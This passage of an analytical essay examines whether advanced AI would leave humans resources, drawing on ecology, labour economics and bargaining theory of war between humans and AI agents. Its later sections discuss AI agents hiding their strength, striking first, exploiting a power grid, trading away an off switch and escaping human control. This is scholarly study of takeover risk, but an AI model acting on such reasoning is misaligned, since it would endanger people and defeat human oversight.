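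Bardi expects people and machines to compete for land, which people farm and machines could cover with solar panels. But he thinks they would eventually occupy different areas, like trees and grass on either side of a mountain's treeline. Solar panels do best in deserts, where few people live, and Bardi estimates that 30% to 40% of the world's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. Space suits machines even better because sunlight there is stronger and almost constant. He expects AI systems to move there and leave most of Earth's surface to people, though they would first mine whatever minerals remained.

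The forum essay on economic separation, described earlier, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. The essay argues that a superintelligence would value different things from people, and that people need only make Earth slightly harder to take apart than the rest of the solar system. A critic replied that humanity's higher aims have always required more farming and mining, so an AI system with refined tastes might still need a lot of rock and energy.

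Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations to work out when two competitors can coexist. If N₁ is the number of people and N₂ the number of machines,

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ · (1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ · (1 − (N₂ + βN₁)/K₂).

K₁ and K₂ are the largest numbers of people and machines that could live without the other, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when resources are plentiful. α measures how much one machine takes from people's resources, compared with what one more person would take. β is the same for a person's effect on machines. Both can survive in a stable balance if

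αK₂ < K₁ and βK₁ < K₂.

The first condition requires that even the largest possible number of machines leave room for some people. If Earth could support 10 billion people or 10 billion machines, and α and β are both 0.5, the conditions hold and the numbers settle at about 6.7 billion each. If machines spread into space and K₂ rises to 10 trillion, people survive only if α falls below 0.001 on average. That would happen if nearly all the new machines used only resources from space, but not if each still took a little metal from Earth or blocked a little of its sunlight.

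The growth rates don't appear in these conditions, so fast reproduction alone doesn't drive people out, though it does affect how quickly they would feel the competition. The equations treat K₁, K₂, α and β as fixed, but α would probably be highest at the start, when every machine needed materials from Earth, and fall as industry moved elsewhere. People could lose their land and energy early on, even if the final conditions would have let them live comfortably. The equations also leave out laws, armies and property, which can protect people but which Paramecium don't have.

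Bardi's treeline comparison has another weakness. Grass survives above the treeline because trees can't live there, but solar panels still produce some power under cloudy skies. Bardi argues that limited mineral supplies would make machines concentrate on the sunniest places. That would protect cloudy regions only while minerals stayed scarce, and an industry that could mine the Moon or the asteroids might have plenty. Bardi wrote the essay "with Claude", an AI model. He ends it by hoping that AI systems will be merciful, but supports this hope only with literary and religious examples.

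### What it would cost to spare Earth

If machines could use Earth as well as space, Earth's survival would depend partly on how much they would lose by leaving it alone. The best-known loss is sunlight. Earth receives so little of the Sun's output that the builders of a Dyson swarm could leave a gap for it and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence that didn't care about people would likewise not give up even a tiny share of its energy for them.

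The table compares this cost with others, using standard astronomical values.

| What an agent would give up | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 parts in ten billion | the Sun's output |
| Earth's mass | 3 parts in a million | the solar system's mass |
| Earth's mass | about half | the mass of the four rocky planets |
| One year's delay in leaving for other galaxies | 1.8 parts in ten billion | the space it could ever reach |

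An agent short of building material would give up more by leaving Earth's rock and metal alone than by leaving its sunlight. But because Earth's gravity is stronger, taking the whole planet apart would require about eight times as much energy per kilogram as taking Mercury apart. An agent would therefore have good reason to start with Mercury and the asteroids, though Earth would become more attractive as they ran out.

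An agent that wanted to use the Sun's matter might prefer to dismantle the star rather than let it burn. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy in its mass. The agent could still keep people alive with artificial light, but it would do so only if it had some reason to. Fusing about 275 kilograms of hydrogen a second would replace all of Earth's sunlight, and doing this for a billion years would use only about four trillionths of the Sun's mass.

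Slower growth in the early years could set an agent back far more than losing sunlight would. Suppose it kept its industry on Earth below the level at which waste heat would warm the planet by 3 °C. By the figures given earlier, an agent that ignored people could expand to nearly 40 times that level before the surface reached boiling point. The restrained agent would therefore be just over five doublings behind when both moved into space, or about five years if industry doubled annually. If it held its energy use to the present human total, it would be more than 13 years behind.

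How much this delay matters depends on the agent's patience. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A ship that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is

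3 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A five-year delay would reduce the total resources an agent could ever reach by about one part in a billion. That loss would matter little to an agent that wanted as much as possible in the very long run, unless a rival used those years to get ahead. But an agent that wanted results within 20 years would be five doublings behind, with only about 3% of what it could otherwise have had by then. Impatient agents would therefore be more dangerous to people on Earth, even if their goals required far fewer resources in total.

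People who expect an AI system to spare Earth can accept Yudkowsky's comparison and still reject his conclusion. When the same essay appeared on an online forum as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one reader agreed that superintelligences that didn't care about people would not spare them any sunlight. That leaves open whether superintelligences would care slightly. By the theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent would certainly take something if it cared less about people than about what it could gain from Earth. For a patient agent with most of the universe in reach, that gain is about a billionth of the total, so very little concern could be enough to spare Earth. If rivals confined the agent to the solar system, the concern needed would be thousands of times greater.

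Yudkowsky doubts that concern for humans would arise by chance. Arnault doesn't have enough money to spend $77 on each of three billion different things, and far more than three billion things are possible. But developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for helping people, which makes some concern for humans more likely than concern for a particular asteroid. Nobody knows whether that concern would last as a system became more capable, or what form it would take. An agent with only slight concern might also satisfy it in whatever way used the fewest resources. Yudkowsky calculates that all human bodies together use about 800 gigawatts, less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An agent could keep everyone alive on little more than that and still take the oceans, the forests and most of the land.

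Trade is the other reason an indifferent agent might leave people their resources. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the agent might still produce more by taking Earth's sunlight than people could produce with it. He compares trading with a superintelligence to selling Arnault a cookie for $77, which would work only if Arnault couldn't get the same cookie for less elsewhere. His reply is convincing for an agent that already has its own mines, factories and robots. It is weaker for the early years, when an agent would still need human workers and human-run chip factories. Earth's resources would also matter most to its growth in those years, and people could still withhold them.

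## How humans could lose resources through prices alone

People could lose land and energy without theft if machines or their owners outbid them. Every seller would gain and anyone could bid, but people who couldn't match the price would go without. Economists disagree about whether wages would be high enough to prevent this once machines could do every job.

### What comparative advantage promises

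The gains from trade that Ricardo described depend on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should specialise in the good it can produce while giving up the least of other goods. Here is an invented example with two goods, machine parts and building repairs.

| | Parts in a day | Or repairs in a day | Parts given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| One person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

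The robot is better than the person at both making parts and doing repairs, but it gives up making two parts for each repair it does, while she gives up only half a part. Both sides gain if she does the repairs and sells them for anything between half a part and two parts each. At one part per repair, she earns two parts a day instead of the one she could make herself, and the robot's owner gets each repair for one part instead of two.

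The owner will never pay more than two parts for a repair, because the robot could do it for that. So she can earn at most four parts a day. Now suppose the land that grows her food could also hold solar panels, and someone offers five parts a day for it to power more robots. She still gains from trade, since four parts are better than one, but she can't afford the land that feeds her. Comparative advantage guarantees that trade leaves her better off, but she may still earn too little to live on.

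In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even where AI does the work better, as long as computing power stays limited. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour and a human doctor $200, but the same computing power could produce $2,000 if used for engineering. Replacing the human doctor with AI would add $800 of care but lose $2,000 of engineering, so the human doctor keeps the job. Smith thinks this would hold however cheap AI became, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it.

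Smith's argument needs a limit that affects machines but not people. Chips could provide one, because people can live without them and each new generation of chip factories costs more to build. But people need energy and land too. When he first made the argument in 2024, Smith already accepted that AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. In a note added two years later, he describes the loss of land and energy as the real economic danger and calls for laws to limit how much of them data centres can use. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how long chips will be scarcer than energy, and robots that could build chip factories would shorten that time.

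### What a worker would earn

In the example above, the person's two repairs save a fifth of a robot's day, so she can earn at most a fifth of what the robot earns. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar rule for a whole economy. Restrepo, who advises the AI developer Anthropic on economics, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work. Once it does every job that growth depends on, a worker with skill s earns at most

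w(s) = A · CEU(s).

A is the output that one more unit of computing would produce, and CEU(s) is the amount of computing needed to replace the worker. Wages stay above zero because computing is never free, but their share of output falls to almost zero. People may still do some work, perhaps in hotels or theatres, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up with lower wages than they had before AGI. If they could, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce as they did before, so a competitive economy would have to pay them at least that much. He concedes that this argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because workers in the zone would have to pay the new, higher prices for them. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own land as well as their labour. That is true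 of people as a group, but tenants own no land, so their wages could fall without any rental income to make up for it.

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) models how quickly wages could fall once machines can replace workers. Wages then follow the price of computers. In Hanson's example, that price halves every two years while output doubles about every 18 months, so over ten years wages would fall to a thirty-second of their starting level and output would grow about ninetyfold. People who lived on wages could starve, even as anyone who kept a fixed share of the economy's capital became far richer. Wages could still rise with output if buyers insisted on being served by people.

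Hanson also cited a highly uncertain projection that growth would speed up to about this pace around 2025, which has not happened. The link between wages and the price of machines doesn't depend on the date, but the failed projection is a reason to be cautious about any timetable.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the years before machines can do everything. They rank tasks by how much computing each one takes, and machines take over from the easy end. If machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, workers remain scarce and well paid only while

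K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

Capital, such as robots and factories, is measured here in units that each do as much work as one worker on an automated task. When machines can do 90% of tasks, the economy needs more than nine units of capital per worker to keep wages up. At 99%, it needs more than 99 units. If investment falls behind automation, a worker ends up earning only what a unit of capital earns.

In one simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do every task. With the parameters used, wages fall nearly two-thirds below their starting level, even though output eventually grows by 18% a year. If AI instead automates many tasks quickly but leaves some very hard ones, wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up with automation.

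A fixed supply of land or minerals makes the outlook for wages worse. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages rise forever if automation is slow. When they add a fixed resource that earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after 25. The shortage makes further investment less profitable, so capital stops growing while automation continues. This version leaves out faster innovation, which would push wages up. A survey by Trammell and Korinek concludes that wages may rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources matter.

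### Why better technology may not make land affordable

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts land into a standard formula for output:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1.

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is all labour, whether by people or machines, K is capital, and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage is aY/L and the rent on a hectare is cY/W, where a and c are the shares of income that go to labour and land. Suppose labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, land and technology stay fixed, and land earns a tenth of income. Wages then halve and rents rise about 500-fold. Technology that doubled productivity would bring wages back to where they began.

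It would also double the rent. Dividing one formula by the other gives

wage ÷ rent = (a/c) · (W/L).

A cancels out, so general progress raises wages and rents in the same proportion, and a worker can rent no more land than before. With a thousand times as much labour in the economy, a day's wage would rent a thousandth as much land. Some kinds of progress could still help, such as growing more food on each hectare. The formula assumes that land always earns the same share of income, and rents would rise less if machines could do without land.

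Barnett guesses a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that they will within 100. These odds don't come from the model. He thinks innovation could keep wages high for many years, but not forever, because even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. He also explains why starvation would no longer limit how far wages fall. When workers starved in the past, labor became scarcer and the survivors' pay recovered. Machines could replace the workers who died, and might need less energy than a person does.

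Forecasts for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32% higher by 2030 and pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs grows faster than it otherwise would.

Barnett also separates wages from living standards. In a later essay, *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that most people will live much better as wages collapse, because they also have income from sources such as investments. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The prediction agrees with Hanson's model only for people who own something or receive support from those who do.

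### What happened to working horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses were still better at pulling things than at anything else, so their comparative advantage had not changed. Feed became cheaper, but Smith explains that stables took up urban land and horses took up people's time, and both became more valuable in other uses. Comparative advantage therefore didn't guarantee that a horse's work would cover the cost of keeping it.

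The analogy between people and the horses that tractors replaced fails because horses owned nothing, while people own nearly everything today and many of them can vote. Horses also received no wages, and their owners decided whether they would breed. If horses had held even a small fixed share of the tractor industry, they could have bought all the hay they wanted.

People without property or political power are closer to the horses' position. Smith cites a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions and that cash-crop farming is thought to have made worse. The market sent local resources to richer people far away.

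People keep many of the remaining horses because they enjoy them. Korinek and Suh consider a human equivalent, "nostalgic jobs" such as priest or judge, which society reserves for people even when machines could do them. If there were enough of these jobs, wages would keep growing, but the jobs would last only as long as the people paying for them wanted humans to do them.

### A fifth of a hectare

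The world has about 0.2 hectares (2,000 square metres) of cropland per person. Solar panels covering half of one person's share would produce an average of about 40 kilowatts across day, night and the seasons, or 350,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year.

The panels would have a peak output of about 220 kilowatts. Suppose they cost $700 per kilowatt to install, last 25 years, have to earn their owner 7% a year, and need $10 of upkeep per kilowatt each year. They would then cost about $15,400 a year, or 4.4 cents per kWh. Whatever the electricity earns above that is the most the owner could pay in rent.

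| Price of electricity per kWh | Yearly sales | Left for rent after panel costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | $10,500 | a loss of $4,900 |
| 5 cents | $17,500 | $2,100 |
| 10 cents | $35,000 | $19,600 |

Wheat from the same land would sell for roughly $200 a year, before the farmer's costs. Solar panels would earn more than that if their electricity sold for 0.06 cents per kWh above cost.

Farmland still grows food because solar companies have plenty of other places to build, and competition keeps the price of solar power close to the cost of producing it. Panels on all the world's cropland would produce about 16 times as much energy as humanity now uses. Today's economy has no use for that much, but an industry that started at the present world total and doubled its energy use every year would reach it in four years. The heat limit wouldn't protect farmland, because that much energy is only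 about 6% of the amount that would warm Earth by 3 °C.

As panels replaced crops, food would become more expensive, which would help farmers keep the remaining land. Many people in rich countries could pay an extra $2,100 a year for food, but someone living on $3 a day has only about $1,100 a year for everything. Hunger would therefore start among the poorest, long before panels covered all the farmland.

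### What cheap power from space would cap

A backstop price is the cost of a practically unlimited substitute, and it caps the price of a scarce resource. If satellites could deliver any amount of power to the ground at 5 cents per kWh, nobody would keep paying much more than that for electricity on Earth. No solar company could then afford more than about $2,100 in rent for the fifth of a hectare, and if satellite power fell to 4.4 cents, it could afford no rent at all. Orbital data centres could have a similar effect without sending power to the ground, by giving AI companies an alternative to buying electricity on Earth.

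The price cap works only once builders can add supply as fast as demand grows. Orbital power is still far too expensive to provide that supply, and a shortage of rockets could keep prices on Earth above the eventual cap for years. Solar panels in deserts could limit prices sooner, though they need long transmission lines or data centres built nearby.

Cheap power can only partly replace the other things people need. It can replace river water fairly well, since desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes 3 to 4 kWh, or 15 to 20 cents' worth at 5 cents per kWh. Replacing farmland would take far more electricity. If indoor farms turned 1% of their electricity into edible calories, feeding one person would take about 12 kilowatts of continuous power, which would cost $5,300 a year. That would cap food prices, but at a level far above what the poorest could pay. Power from orbit could not provide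 another place to live near family and friends. The machines' owners might also want land for factories and mines, and the price of electricity puts no direct limit on what they would pay for it.

### Who owns the machines and the land

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think this will be true in the future, though it wasn't in the past. Until now, capital has needed workers. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so extra capital has lowered its own returns and raised wages. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would remove this limit on inequality, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

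Ownership is very unequal today. On the Gini scale, 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. In the United States, the Gini figure is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares. Private companies now hold 19% of the country's corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, and most people can't invest in them directly.

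Owning a house protects people from rising land rents less than it might seem. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value lies in the building or its closeness to other people. Because such land is cheap, people who expect rents to soar could partly protect themselves by buying some now. People without savings can't do that, and if everyone else tried, the price would rise.

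Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) argues that labour's share of income would fall to zero only in an extreme case, if machines were perfect substitutes for people or if capital kept growing forever without its returns falling too low. A need for land would reduce those returns, and rapid progress would make machines obsolete sooner. Capital's share might therefore stop rising at 60% or 80%.

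The reply's point about labour's share is fair, but the role of land is little comfort to workers. When land limits growth, landowners can charge more for it, and in Korinek and Suh's model the same shortage drives wages down. Whether workers can buy food depends on their wage and the price of food, not on whether labour's share is zero or 20%.

*Dos Capital*, another reply, criticizes people in these debates for often leaving important assumptions unstated. Smith does state his assumption that humans own the AI and receive its profits. He lists a separate worry that AI might successfully demand to own itself. An AI agent with its own aims and control of a company's money could bid for land like any other buyer, but its earnings would not go to people as dividends.

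### Taxes, shared ownership and reserved land

Trammell and Patel argue that only a global and highly progressive tax on capital would prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous than they have ever been. Economic Forces objects that as long as people still work alongside machines, taxing capital leads to fewer machines and lower wages. A tax on land rent mostly avoids this problem, because owners can't respond by reducing the supply of land.

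A land tax could also protect people however high rents rose. If governments collected all the rent on the world's cropland and shared it equally, each person would receive enough to rent 0.2 hectares, the average share, whether that cost $80 or $20,000. A tax that took half the rent would cover half the cost. The scheme would have to be global, because some countries have little farmland, and assessors would have to value the land separately from the panels on it.

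Shared ownership of machines is another option. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. In Hanson's model, people could prosper on this income if they kept a constant share of capital. But if a fund paid out everything it earned while the rest of the economy doubled every year, its share would fall to about a thousandth of its original size in ten years. The fund would have to reinvest enough to keep its share, which voters in need of money might not accept.

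Governments could also reserve land and water for people regardless of price, much as they protect national parks. This guarantees food directly, whereas a payment buys less if food prices rise. If all cropland were reserved, the machine industry would forgo usable electricity equal to less than 0.2% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. Governments would need to ban the sale or lease of reserved land to machine owners, because people in debt might otherwise give it up one plot at a time.

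All these remedies depend on political power, and the owners of machines may come to hold most of it. Trammell and Patel warn that concentrated ownership of capital brings concentrated political and military power. Smith thinks a few owners are unlikely to let everyone else starve, because societies have not usually allowed it. The votes against data centres support his view for now. But people have influence partly because others need their work. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed." A strike would then achieve nothing, and a government that taxed machines would no longer need taxes from workers.

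This is a reason to set up such protections early, although later governments can weaken them. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help close a budget gap. Reserved land might be harder to take back, because the people living on it would notice at once. An AI agent outside human control might ignore any of these protections.

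## When rivals share and when they fight

Laws that reserve land or share out profits protect people only while somebody can enforce them. Rivals who answer to no court still have a reason to share, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fight when they could always have agreed on some division that left both sides better off. He was writing about states, but his argument can apply to any two parties that can hurt each other and care about what they end up with, such as two companies, or people and AI agents.

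### The bargaining range

Suppose humans and a group of AI agents want the same resources, worth 1 in total. If they fight, humans win everything with probability p. Fighting costs humans h and costs the agents a. On average, war is then worth p − h to humans and 1 − p − a to the agents. Both sides prefer peace if the humans' share, x, satisfies

p − h < x < p + a.

The divisions between these limits form the bargaining range. Its width is h + a, so it exists whenever fighting would cause either side any losses. With p = 0.8 and h = a = 0.1, any deal that gives humans between 70% and 90% is better for both sides than war.

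The range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war depends on their power, not their needs. If humans had only a 5% chance of winning, war would have a negative expected value for them (0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05), and they would be better off accepting no share than fighting. Peace between very unequal parties can therefore leave people as badly off as rising prices could.

### Why rivals miss a good deal

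Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to lie about them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Fearon points out that the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had said it was stronger than they thought, and that explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. An AI agent that had found a way into a power grid would face the same difficulty, since demonstrating the attack would let engineers fix the vulnerability.

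Uncertainty about an opponent's strength can make even a large risk of war worth taking. Suppose humans think the agents are equally likely to be weak, with a 30% chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 60% chance. As before, each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Both types would accept an offer of half the resources, which would leave humans with 0.5. Only weak agents would accept 0.2. If humans offered 0.2, they would keep 0.8 if the agents were weak and expect 0.3 from war if they were strong, for an average of 0.55. The lower offer is therefore better for humans on average, even though it brings a 50% chance of war.

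Rivals may also want something that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Fearon thinks this rarely explains a war, because rivals can take turns, pay each other or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that if two sides have even odds of winning a prize by fighting, tossing a coin for it gives them the same odds without the damage. But the loser of the toss may fight anyway. Most of what people and AI systems might compete for, such as energy and land, is easy to divide into small units.

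A coin toss that the loser won't accept is an example of a commitment problem, in which a deal good for both sides fails because one side will later be able and willing to break it. A first-strike advantage can cause the same problem, because each side must then get enough from peace to resist the temptation to attack. No stable deal exists if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, as a share of the disputed resource's value. If each side would lose 10% of that value, a stable deal is impossible once the advantage exceeds 20 percentage points. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have caused many wars on their own, since rivals have usually lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

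### Why a stronger rival tomorrow can mean war today

Shifts in power cause a more serious commitment problem. Suppose humans would win a war against AI agents with probability 0.8 today, but with probability only 0.3 from the next period on. Fighting costs each side 0.1 of whatever is at stake. Today's resources make up 0.1 of the total value and everything later makes up 0.9, so the whole is again worth 1. If humans fight now, they can expect

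0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

If they wait, the most that the agents can give them today is everything, which is worth 0.1. From the next period on, the agents could win a war with probability 0.7, leaving them with 0.6 after costs. They would never settle for less than that, so humans can count on 0.4 at most. The best possible peace is therefore worth

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.

Humans do better by attacking, even though both sides know all these numbers and neither wants war for its own sake. The agents would prefer a deal, because war today is worth only 0.1 to them. They would promise humans two-thirds of all future resources, which would be just enough to prevent the attack if humans believed the promise. But humans know that the agents could get more by breaking it once they were stronger. Fearon stresses that a weakening side may attack because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept,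 even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

Modest changes to the example would prevent the war. Humans would wait if their later chance of winning were at least 0.57, if fighting reduced each side's payoff by at least 0.23, or if the future made up no more than half of the total value. Patience makes war more attractive here because the winner keeps the gains for so long, although patience usually helps rivals cooperate. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) likewise conclude in *Economics of Conflict* that rivals who care more about the future may fight where short-sighted ones would settle.

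Powell gives a general rule: war follows when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. For very patient rivals and a single shift, war is certain if

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the change in the chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in one period is too much.

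The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In the example, peace becomes possible if the same fall, from 0.8 to 0.3, happens evenly over seven periods and the agents let humans have nearly everything in the meantime. If an AI-run industry doubled every year, the shift might happen too fast for that.

### Whether abundance keeps the peace

Now suppose future resources grow tenfold, as they might if industry spread into space. Today's resources are still worth 0.1, but future ones are worth 9 instead of 0.9. What humans should do depends on whether a war would stop the growth.

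| Case | Value to humans of fighting now | Value of the best peace | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.7 | 0.46 | attack |
| Tenfold growth, which the winner of a war also gets | 0.7 × 9.1 ≈ 6.4 | 0.1 + 0.4 × 9 = 3.7 | attack |
| Tenfold growth, which a war now would prevent | 0.7 | 3.7 | wait |

If the winner also gets the growth, abundance raises the value of victory even more than it raises the value of peace. Humans gain 0.24 by attacking when nothing grows, and almost 2.7 when the future grows tenfold. These figures assume that the damage grows with the prize. If the damage stayed the same, attacking would be even more attractive.

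If a war now would prevent the growth, humans should wait even if the agents later drive the hardest bargain they can. Fighting then would still bring humans 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, more than twice what attacking now would bring.

Peace probably matters most for growth in the early years, when machines still depend on human workers and suppliers. A war that wrecked chip factories and launch pads could set back industry in space for decades. Later, a side that captured working machines could keep growing with little delay, since a Dyson swarm, for example, would collect the same amount of sunlight whoever owned it.

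Abundance can also prevent war if a small share is enough to satisfy people. Suppose people would be content with a twentieth of the enlarged future and no happier with more. They would not attack today, because war would give them only an 80% chance of the share that peace guarantees. In the next period they would still rather fight than accept less than a twentieth, and the agents would lose far more than that in a war, so the agents would have good reason to leave people their share. But this works only while people can credibly threaten to fight, and an agent with unlimited wants would keep looking for a way to take the last twentieth without a war.

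The claim that space is large enough for everyone therefore holds only if war would prevent the growth or the rivals want only limited amounts, and the size of space guarantees neither.

### Resources that are also sources of power

Sharing is harder when the disputed resource helps decide who would win a war. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. Fearon reports that the Finns were reluctant largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that Fearon thinks both clearly wanted to avoid.

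Energy, chip factories and launch sites are resources of this kind, because each makes its owner stronger in the next dispute. Powell finds that rivals can avoid war over such resources by transferring them in small enough pieces. If war would destroy a share d of the prize, it becomes certain only if a single transfer shifts the chance of winning by at least about d/(1 − d). When d is a fifth, this threshold is again 25 percentage points.

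An industry in space could cause such a jump when it reached full closure, meaning that it no longer needed imports. If chips were its last import, a deal that let AI agents make them would immediately end people's power to stop the industry's growth.

### When arms pay better than production

Rivals at peace may still spend heavily on weapons, because their chances in a war affect what they can demand in a deal. Economists describe this with a contest function. In the commonest version, humans' chance of winning is

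p = Hᵐ/(Hᵐ + Aᵐ),

where H and A are the amounts of arms that humans and AI agents have, and m measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. If humans have twice as many arms, they win 59% of the time with m = 0.5, 67% with m = 1 and 89% with m = 3.

Suppose two equal sides each split their resources between arms and production, then compete for everything that both have produced. Each side adds arms until the extra share it would win is worth no more than the output it gives up. The fraction of resources that each spends on arms is then

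m/(1 + m).

That is a fifth when m = 0.25 and a half when m = 1. Each side gets the same share as if neither had armed, but the total is much smaller.

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) finds that rivals can coexist without a ruler only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Either condition could fail between people and AI systems. A cyberattack that disabled most of an opponent's defences could make a small advantage decisive, and machine owners who outbid people for farmland could push the incomes of the poorest below that minimum.

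*Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) showed that, other things being equal, the side whose resources are less productive has more power. A more productive side gives up more output for each weapon it makes, so it has more reason to keep producing. People might therefore put a larger share of their effort into defence than a more productive machine industry would, but a big enough difference in size would outweigh this. If people put all their output into arms and an industry a thousand times as large put in 1%, the industry would still have ten times as many arms.

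The cost of staying armed can be a reason for war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He added that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment. Powell explains that war can be attractive because the victor can stop paying for defence. If two sides have even odds and war costs each 0.1, either would do better to fight once deterrence took more than 0.1 of the total resources in every period. The United States never launched such a war, so leaders can resist this temptation, at least when the other side can do terrible damage.

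### Why people and AI agents might fail to agree

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the bargaining model to AI agents that have goals in conflict with people's and roughly as much power as humanity. Goldstein leaves out far stronger systems because a party that could win while losing almost nothing would have little reason to bargain.

Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war. Nobody can convert an AI benchmark score into a chance of winning, and there has been no earlier war between people and machines to learn from. Developers also have little insight into how their systems will pursue a goal. People may overrate their chances because they think of AI systems as tools that could never fight back.

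He also expects power to shift quickly, as developers add computing power and AI systems help to improve their successors. Sudden jumps in ability would be especially dangerous. The evidence that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow is weaker than it looks, because a pass-or-fail test can make steady progress appear sudden. But even steady progress could be too fast for negotiators.

Some agreements would themselves shift power between humans and AI agents. Agents that accepted an off switch would become weaker, and humans who gave up the switch would lose power over them. Even a limited right for agents to improve themselves would allow a limited shift in power.

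A rising AI agent that expected a preventive attack would have reason to strike first or hide its strength. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI system would try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat. In the worked example above, the AI would be right to see humans as a threat, because they do better by attacking.

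Goldstein then asks whether a war would stay limited once it began. Human enemies often respect limits that both can recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, partly because each has cities and civilians that the other could harm. AI agents may have no civilians, and their data centres may be in human cities. He illustrates the problem with the payoffs below, where the first number in each pair is the humans' payoff.

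| | Agents fight a total war | Agents fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Humans fight a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. By these numbers, each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

A similar table can describe the choice between attacking and keeping the peace. Suppose a surprise attack on a peaceful rival yields 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the other payoffs stay the same. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 0.1, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If trade raised the payoff when both sides keep the peace from 0.4 to 0.6, each side would again prefer peace, as long as it thought the other was more than 50% likely to choose peace too.

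### Whether legal rights for AI agents would help

This kind of trade is one reason to give AI agents legal rights. Goldstein suggests property and contract rights, which he and Peter Salib discuss further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). An agent that could keep what it earned would have something to lose in a war.

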